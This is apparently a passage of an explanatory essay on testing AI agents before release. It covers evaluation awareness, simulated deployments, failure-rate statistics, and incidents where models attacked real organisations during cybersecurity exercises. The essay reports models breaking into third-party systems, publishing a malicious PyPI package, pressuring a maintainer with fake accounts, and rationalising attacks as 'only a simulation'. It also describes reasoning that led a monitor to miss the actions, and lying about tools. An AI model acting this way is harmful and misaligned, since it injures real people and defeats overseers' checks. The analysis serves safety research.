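The obvious remedy is to remove the cues by giving the staging copy ordinary addresses, plausible customers and a normal clock. In safety research, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, setting their tests in realistic coding work at an AI laboratory. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Because both models took the same tests, this difference doesn't show that the realism helped. Opus 4.5 may also have recognised the tests without mentioning it.

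*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* concludes that a model's awareness of being tested depends more on whether the task is plausible than on whether the scenario is realistic. Models may therefore be less likely to recognise an ordinary preview as a test, because it involves work that companies really do, such as closing dormant accounts. The blackmail experiment, by contrast, needed an unreachable chief executive and an imminent deadline to push the model towards one harmful choice.

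It is hard to check whether a preview is realistic enough. Asking the model whether it is being tested puts the idea of a test into the prompt and assumes that it answers honestly. Reading its reasoning misses anything it doesn't write down. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of method for reading activations on their § model, including ten versions of the direction-based approach, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. They consider this an easy case, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. The uncertainty has practical consequences. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model talked so often about being evaluated.

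In the formula, the preview is accurate when $d = f$, so a realistic preview should raise as much suspicion as live work does, rather than none. Live work does raise some. Before its special training, Donnelly and colleagues' model wrote that it might be under evaluation in 9.5% of a sample of real users' conversations. Checking whether a preview matches live work in this respect requires records of live work. OpenAI's simulated deployments, which start from real conversations, are partly an attempt to achieve that match.

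For many jobs, the easier approach is to replay the previewed actions or, as Caper does, keep their results, so that it doesn't matter whether the model recognises the test. These methods help only with the model's behaviour, and a package that behaves harmlessly during inspection can still misbehave later.

If the agent has to run again, the company can give it the same cues in the preview and the live run. The tool that closes accounts could always reply "request recorded", and the surrounding program would pass on only the live requests. The reply wouldn't show which run the agent was in. But it also wouldn't show during the live run that the billing service had rejected an invoice, so somebody else would have to deal with the half-closed account.

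## Models that take the live world for a simulation

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a live run as a rehearsal. If the agent with the dormant accounts decides that it is working on a staging copy, it may close accounts that hold money without asking first, and real customers would lose their balances. In 2026, several AI companies and a government institute found that their models had attacked real organisations during what should have been exercises. In some runs, the model repeatedly wrote that nothing around it was real.

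### Four incidents in seven runs

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported a break-in by its own models, which prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among runs that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported in September that it had found nothing else as serious.

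All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises from one outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Anthropic also didn't specify in the prompts which systems the models were allowed to attack. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

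- *Claude Opus 4.7* (four runs) couldn't find the flag and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.
- *Claude Mythos 5* (one run) published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it, within an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter that company's database.
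- *An internal research model* (one run) lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It looked for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* (one run) accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. It got into a third party's computer, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

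Only two of these models, Mythos 5 and the research model, took the live world for a simulation, writing that the internet they had reached was a replica. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. The Opus 4.6 version never called its surroundings simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning steps it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise.

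These mistakes need different remedies. Anthropic tested this on Opus 4.7 by resampling, which involves cutting a transcript at a chosen point, editing it and having the model continue from there many times. With the transcript unedited, the model accessed the real company's system in about 69% of continuations. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%), because Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real. The missing information was that it didn't have permission. A notice to that effect on the company's system cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data and changed nothing. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the figure to zero.

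### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). The models had wrong information about their surroundings, and cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so such details weren't clear evidence that a target was real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped without being told to.

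By September, Anthropic had identified two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, because it had relied on Claude's own statements. The July report followed a quick reading of the transcripts, while the September assessment tested the models' statements with experiments.

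The experiments also made the research model's decision to stop look lucky. When Anthropic resampled from the point where the model had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

$$1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 43\%$$

If the chances weren't independent, it might have continued indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

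The same model gave up quickly when Anthropic added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. Every continuation from the point where the target machine shut down then ended within four turns. This suggests that a working way to end the task might have prevented the research model's attack, and perhaps the one by Opus 4.6 too.

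### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 run the most worrying and did its most detailed experiments on that transcript. It first tested whether the model could recognise real systems. Separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool output without the rest of the transcript and judged 79% of them to be probably real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as simulated 72% of the time, and 27% of the time it did not address whether they were real.

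The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model was working on a task, and any mention of the matter was unprompted. The original had also read that it had no internet access, which is a good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose it started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic output was twice as likely to come from the real internet. Ten independent outputs would bring the odds to about even. But a very good replica would produce nearly the same outputs, so each one would barely change the odds.

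The research model is a fairer comparison because it spent a long time explicitly working out whether the internet was real. It classed 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy classed 66% of it as real. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. The bias seems genuine, though smaller than in the Mythos 5 figures.

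Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers, but the figure was close to zero by the time it published. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

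Anthropic next tested whether better evidence would change the model's behaviour. It edited the tool outputs just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding details such as genuine-looking certificates. The share of continuations in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Edits at an earlier point, before the model had done anything harmful, also produced no clear change in how often it acted outside the exercise. That share ranged from 74% to 89% whether the added evidence looked real or fake.

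A single unambiguous statement in the tool output that the host was live on the public internet, not a replica, worked much better. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So it could respond to the difference between real and simulated targets, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Instructions became less effective within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, the model stopped at once in 90% of continuations. When the model had worked for one turn after the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns, in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action partly because it has already been following it.

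Anthropic has only weak evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was not in a simulation. The evidence comes from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, but the tool can invent things. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the tool's output suggested that something was real. Whether the model was deceiving itself or was just careless, its statements were a poor guide to its actions for someone relying on a preview.

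### Similar incidents elsewhere

The Claude incidents involved the same supplier and the same misconfiguration. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* links breaches at three AI laboratories to that company and calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. This view has some merit, since proper isolation would have kept the Claude models off the internet. But Mythos 5 behaved in much the same way in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where nobody had left the internet open by mistake.

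UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the owner into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

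Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that run for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its transcript with a summary to save space. The researchers edited one of these summaries to include up to 16 clarifications that the project's owner was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another model generating fake tool results so that nobody could be harmed. Once the summary included about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

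Some of Mythos 5's reasons for calling the owner simulated were very weak. It often argued that the owner must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, it treated the year, 2026, as a sign of a staged environment, although 2026 was the correct year. It had made the same mistake in the PyPI run. This may be because most of its training text was written before 2026. If so, other models could make the same kind of mistake, since people always use a model after its training data ends.

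The two investigations agree closely, but they weren't fully independent because AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate the four incidents, but METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a related subject but draws only on Anthropic's own report.

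Järviniemi and colleagues also cite disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Google. Meta's disclosure concerned an outside company's cybersecurity test of its model Muse Spark 1.1, and Google's concerned unauthorised access to three outside systems. In the best-documented case, which prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This case doesn't clearly belong to the same type. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through an unknown security flaw, while the Claude models used a connection that was already open. METR investigated the OpenAI case, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 agents took part and that their apparent motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. An agent could have that motive without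 mistaking the internet for a simulation.

### When the model is right that nothing is real

To find out how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise. A language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the internet and gave the tested model a task that could be solved only by going out of scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the tested model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. AISI built 100 scenarios of its own and counted how often a model reached the last stage of an attack, where it tried to deliver malicious code.

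| Model | Any severe harm (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both columns. For the other models, the absolute rates differ widely between the columns, partly because Anthropic's definition covers more kinds of harm. Anthropic also warns that its auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use.

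In all of Anthropic's severely harmful runs, the model had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of those runs by Mythos 5, the model treated everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. A model that attacks a company because it has correctly worked out that the company is imaginary may be much safer on the real internet than these runs suggest.

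These runs are weak evidence that the models never do severe harm when they think everything is real. Mythos 5 did severe harm in about 123 of its 150 runs, so at most 27 could have tested this claim. The model may also have adopted the belief that it was in a simulation because it needed an excuse for the action. If so, the match between belief and action would reveal little about what it would do without the excuse.

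The formula that compared preview and live rates shows what this does to a forecast. Suppose that an agent closes accounts without checking in 50% of runs that it takes for a simulation and in 1% of runs that it takes for real. It recognises 80% of previews as simulations. For live runs, OpenAI has reported that a model's reasoning showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. If the agent mistakes that share of live runs for simulations, the rates are

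$$\text{preview: } 0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 1\% \approx 40\%$$

$$\text{live: } 0.0076 \times 50\% + 0.9924 \times 1\% \approx 1.4\%$$

The preview's failure rate is almost thirty times the live rate, but more than a quarter of the live failures come from runs that the agent mistook for simulations. The average live rate can also hide dangerous jobs. The research model decided it was in a simulation in 75% of replays of its long deliberation. If an agent made that mistake in 75% of live runs, the live failure rate would be about 38%, nearly as high as in the preview.

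This calculation assumes that the belief causes the action. That seems roughly true of the research model, which always backed off when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never did when Anthropic wrote that it was simulated. It seems less true of Mythos 5, which mostly kept going even when realistic details changed what it wrote. For a model like that, a more convincing simulation might produce nearly as much harm as an obvious one.

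A model that thinks the websites are fake may be more willing to attack them, but one that thinks its conduct is being tested may behave better, as models often do when they recognise a safety test. Järviniemi and colleagues measured these two suspicions separately. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, while newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models' lower attack rates reflect better values or better recognition of the test.

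GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly this problem could get worse. It attempted delivery in 32% of AISI's runs, but stated in 89% of them that its tool results were invented. The researchers therefore left it out of their main analysis of the original incident. They still recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because models have wrongly said the same thing about live systems. That seems a good reason to investigate, but the 32% rate doesn't predict how often the model would attempt delivery in a live run.

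### Whether training in simulations is the cause

Anthropic suggests that a model might wrongly assume it is in a simulation partly because much of its training takes place in imitation websites and applications, where that assumption is correct. A model that has used thousands of fake online shops and few real ones might reasonably guess that the next one is fake too.

Some training records fit this explanation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying the environment was simulated. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that this was "a sandbox anyway". Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable, much like the exercises that went wrong later.

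Other records fit this explanation less well. If training had rewarded the excuse, its use should have increased, but in the group of computer tasks where it was most common, it fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5 used the excuse more often than Mythos 5 at the end of training (0.21%) but did much less harm in the replication. The explanation also does not easily account for differences between Claude models, since other models were trained in simulated environments too.

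The falling rate isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's count includes only episodes where the model wrote the excuse down. A model could learn to act as though nothing were real without mentioning it, and the count would exclude those episodes.

Anthropic has better evidence for a more specific cause, which is too little training on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when there is no legitimate way to succeed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with such tasks and one without. It released the one without, which employees found more usable, and now thinks this was a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy from midway through Mythos 5's training on a larger set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

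That can't be the full explanation either, because older models such as Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale but did harm in far fewer runs of the replication (21%). Capability may explain part of the difference, since a less capable model with equally poor judgement would meet more obstacles it couldn't overcome. When Mythos 5 held back in AISI's scenarios, it mostly gave practical obstacles as the reason, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack was out of scope or harmful.

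### Acting as if the consequences may be real

An agent that can't reliably tell a rehearsal from a live run should act as if its consequences may be real. Let $p$ be the chance that the run is live, $H$ the cost of a wrong action if it is, and $c$ the cost of checking first. If checking would prevent the mistake, it is worthwhile whenever

$$pH > c$$

If closing the wrong accounts would cost $20,000 and asking the manager costs $20 of working time, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when asked why it was proceeding anyway. Even 1% is ten times too high to justify closing the accounts without asking, and breaking into a stranger's database would usually be much more serious.

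The exchange also shows the weakness of leaving this calculation to the agent, which can lower $p$ to justify continuing. Under a safer rule that doesn't use $p$, the agent should take only actions it would have permission to take if everything were real.

An agent must attack systems to be useful in cybersecurity tests, and it can do so even when they are real, as human testers routinely do with the owner's permission. It needs a clear list of permitted targets, which Anthropic's prompts didn't include. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction remains valid even if the internet is open, whereas the claim can turn out to be false, as it did in all four incidents, and the model then has to guess what else is false.

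People who preview ordinary work often tell the agent that this is only a dry run and nothing will change. If somebody has connected the wrong database, that sentence encourages the agent to be careless with real accounts. A better instruction is "close only the accounts on this list, and ask about any that hold money". Since Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder after a few turns, the surrounding program should repeat the limit just before each closure or, better, enforce it. The agent also needs a way to report that it can't finish.

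A reviewer shouldn't rely only on an agent's own account of whether its environment is simulated. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A manager reading a preview may be just as easy to persuade, so it makes sense to look at the actions before the explanations.

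An agent that follows the same rule everywhere is also easier to preview. Previews will take longer because the agent will stop to ask about accounts that hold money, even in a staging copy, but those questions are among the things the manager needs to see.

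## How well simulated runs forecast failure rates

The manager learns about one run from each preview. If the company starts selling its account-closing agent to other firms, which will run it 100,000 times a year, nobody can read that many previews. But the company can simulate 1,000 runs and forecast the live failure rate from the number that fail.

### What 1,000 clean runs show

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ of them are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

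$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3%, and at that rate the 100,000 live runs would include about 300 failures. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the clean record doesn't show that.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind back to 1934 and notes that demonstrating a very small failure rate takes very many trials. To lower the limit to one failure in 100,000 live runs, the company would need 300,000 simulated runs without a failure, three times the number of live runs it wants to forecast.

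A few failures change the limit less than people might expect. One failure in 1,000 runs raises it to about 0.47%, and two raise it to about 0.63%, so a team that finds a failure has little statistical reason to discard the batch and start again.

### When the limit is too low

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs are 20 test jobs repeated 50 times each. If the job alone determines whether the agent fails, the repeats add no information, so the company has only 20 observations and the limit is 14%. Agents do vary between repeats, so the right limit is somewhere between 0.3% and 14%.

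Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, describe a smart home where a door sensor triggered a lamp. They ran eight sessions of 12 trials each, and in six of them all 12 trials had the same result, so the 96 trials clearly gave much less information than 96 independent trials would have.

The simulated runs also have to be representative of live jobs. If 2% of live jobs involve business accounts and the simulation includes none, the agent could fail on every one of those jobs and the simulation would still record no failures. The upper limit on the live failure rate is then about 2.3%, or 2,300 failures in 100,000 jobs instead of 300.

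Even with the right jobs, a failure limit calculated from simulated runs applies only to the simulator. Zhan and colleagues took 240 light-switching trials that a simulator had passed and repeated them in a real home. The formula would put the failure rate below 1.2%, but a camera recorded 42 failures (17.5%) in which a light was still on when the system checked it a fraction of a second after the command to switch it off. These failures were mild because every light ended up in the right state, but a program that acted on the early check would have been wrong. A second simulator agreed with the first on every case that both could judge, so running it as well would have doubled the number of clean runs without revealing the problem.

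Finally, the company has to count every run it made. Suppose a team tests an agent in batches of 1,000 runs, rewording its instructions after each batch that contains a failure, until a batch has none. If every version really fails 0.3% of the time, each batch has a 5% chance of having no failures, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 batches will have none. This is the optimizer's curse again, with versions of the agent in place of plans. The team can avoid it by testing the chosen version on a new batch, with the size set in advance.

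Some newer bounds remain valid when a team checks results as they arrive. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run will fail in a way not seen before, and the bound holds whenever the team decides to stop. The paper tests the bound on samples from 4,961 recorded coding-agent sessions, where the true chance can be calculated exactly. A simpler estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 1,000 runs produced five such types, the chance that the next run shows a new type is roughly 5 in 1,000. Neither method helps if the agent changes between batches, because the earlier runs then came from a different agent.

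### OpenAI's simulated deployments

In June 2026, OpenAI published a large study comparing forecasts like these with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
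2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model label each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, label real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, false claims to have finished a task and lies about what a tool returned. The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

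The team froze its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. It registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved its software after the model came out, and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team saw the results. The team later corrected two errors, and both corrections made its method look worse. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

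### How the forecasts did

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Williams and colleagues compared it with the "challenging prompts" that OpenAI already used in safety reports, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 across three releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the challenging prompts correctly predicted 7.

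The difference is a little smaller than it appears. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the old and new models both scored zero and the test made no prediction. Without those three, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and the other method in 9 of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, both methods did little better than chance (8 and 9 correct).

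The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15. Errors in the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from much smaller to much larger than that. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
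|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

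Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). This result depended largely on a few common behaviours. The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools better than the no-change assumption did, but it forecast the rate of untrue facts worse by almost exactly the same amount. It also did worse on calculator hacking, which put it behind overall.

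The simulation predicted rates more accurately than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first group contains only behaviours for which assuming no change was badly wrong, and nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a small one is close to noise.

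### Environment error and input error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because the old conversations differ from the ones that people have with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also simulating GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its simulated rate on its own, and $r(5.4)$ for the rate in real use. Then

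$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the full error. The first factor on the right is the input error, because only the conversations differ. The second is the environment error, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same and only the surroundings differ.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment therefore accounted for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real service. They say they have since fixed this.

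When the team used older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is useful for outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's private traffic. Still, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, so the team recommends using the most recent conversations available.

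For the account-closing agent, these results suggest improving the simulated billing service before collecting fresher examples of jobs. The company can also measure its environment error by simulating last month's live jobs with the same agent and comparing the simulated and live failure rates.

### Whether the model could tell

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulated conversations looked like tests. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as real use or evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for each group of traditional tests.

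The traditional tests included maths competition questions and coding benchmarks, so they were easy to recognise as tests. The match between real and simulated conversations is more informative, though not very surprising, since everything before the last reply was real. Under the earlier formula for the gap between live and preview rates, a match this close means recognising tests would barely distort the forecast.

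### Whether a realistic run has realistic consequences

Agents are harder to simulate, because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased model live tools could cause the very harm that the simulation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model write the tool results, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator four kinds of help:

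- the original session, so that it could reuse or adapt real results
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually execute commands
- a searchable record of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed another model the real and simulated endings of the same session and asked which was real. When the simulator had no extra help, the model picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

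This shows that the transcripts looked real to one judge, not that the commands would have had the effects the simulator described. In EnvSimBench, models often predicted a tool's reply correctly but got the changed data wrong. Executing commands in a copy of the code reduces this problem, but only for effects inside the copy.

A better check is to compare simulated rates with known ones. According to OpenAI, when the team simulated GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. This is encouraging for forecasts of misbehaviour that a transcript shows in full, such as lying to the user, but it is weaker evidence that simulations can forecast harm that happens outside the transcript. A similar simulation of the account-closing agent could forecast how often it closes an account without asking, but not how many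 customers would lose money as a result.

A simulation can also be useful without looking real. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) simulated customers of the bank Nubank to test its support agents. Staff correctly identified 70% of the simulated conversations, and about 15% of simulated customers wrote at least 200 words, compared with 0.1% of real ones. Even so, the simulated scores ranked the best and worst of four released versions correctly, swapping only the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

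The live results are better evidence. An agent that Nubank developed with the simulator's help raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points. A model chosen after simulated tests of 29 configurations later added 8.8 points. The first gain was over Nubank's older agent, which handled a narrower range of requests, so it's unclear how much the simulator contributed to it. Alcobaça and colleagues also note that simulating tool results leaves side effects and the bank's own systems untested.

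### Rare failures

More simulated runs help only if the failure is common enough to appear in them. Suppose that one job in 10,000 contains something that makes the agent fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that $m$ test runs contain no such case while $N$ live runs contain at least one:

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of such cases. With 1,000 simulated runs and 100,000 live ones, the chance is 90%. The most likely outcome is no failures in the simulated runs and about ten in the live ones.

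OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder, because somebody has to notice it. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 conversations found no new kinds. If one case were enough to recognise a new behaviour, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit on its rate of about 0.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues assumed more cautiously that at least ten cases would be needed, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours, which gave a limit of 2.9 per 100,000.

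There is little evidence that the audit detects new behaviour. It would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about.

Importance sampling can measure rare failures with fewer runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the researchers alter a model so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the chance that the original model writes output $x$ and $q(x)$ the chance that the altered one does, then

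$$P(\text{harm}) = E_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x\text{ is harmful}\}\right]$$

If the altered model is harmful once in ten outputs and the original once in a million, each harmful output counts on average as 1/100,000 of a case. A few hundred outputs could then replace many millions if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) develops a similar method and points out that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. Both methods estimate the risk for a given prompt, so they don't predict which unusual jobs an agent will get.

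*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes another approach, which divides a rare failure into stages. Suppose the agent misreads "dormant" in 1% of runs, skips checking the list in 1% of those, and then ignores a warning in 1% of the runs where it did both. The whole sequence happens once in a million runs. The company can estimate the rate for each stage from a few thousand runs that start at that stage in a saved copy of the environment. This works only for a sequence that somebody has thought of.

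### Later forecasts and new abilities

OpenAI still uses the method but has published little that would count as a full replication. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the model's safety report, OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation software had changed too much. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, likes the move towards measuring behaviour in real traffic but complains that many results can't be compared with earlier reports because the methods changed.

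In the same system card's checks, the median environment error was a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. The simulation found no calculator hacking in ChatGPT, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version missed about 95% of it in GPT-5.4.

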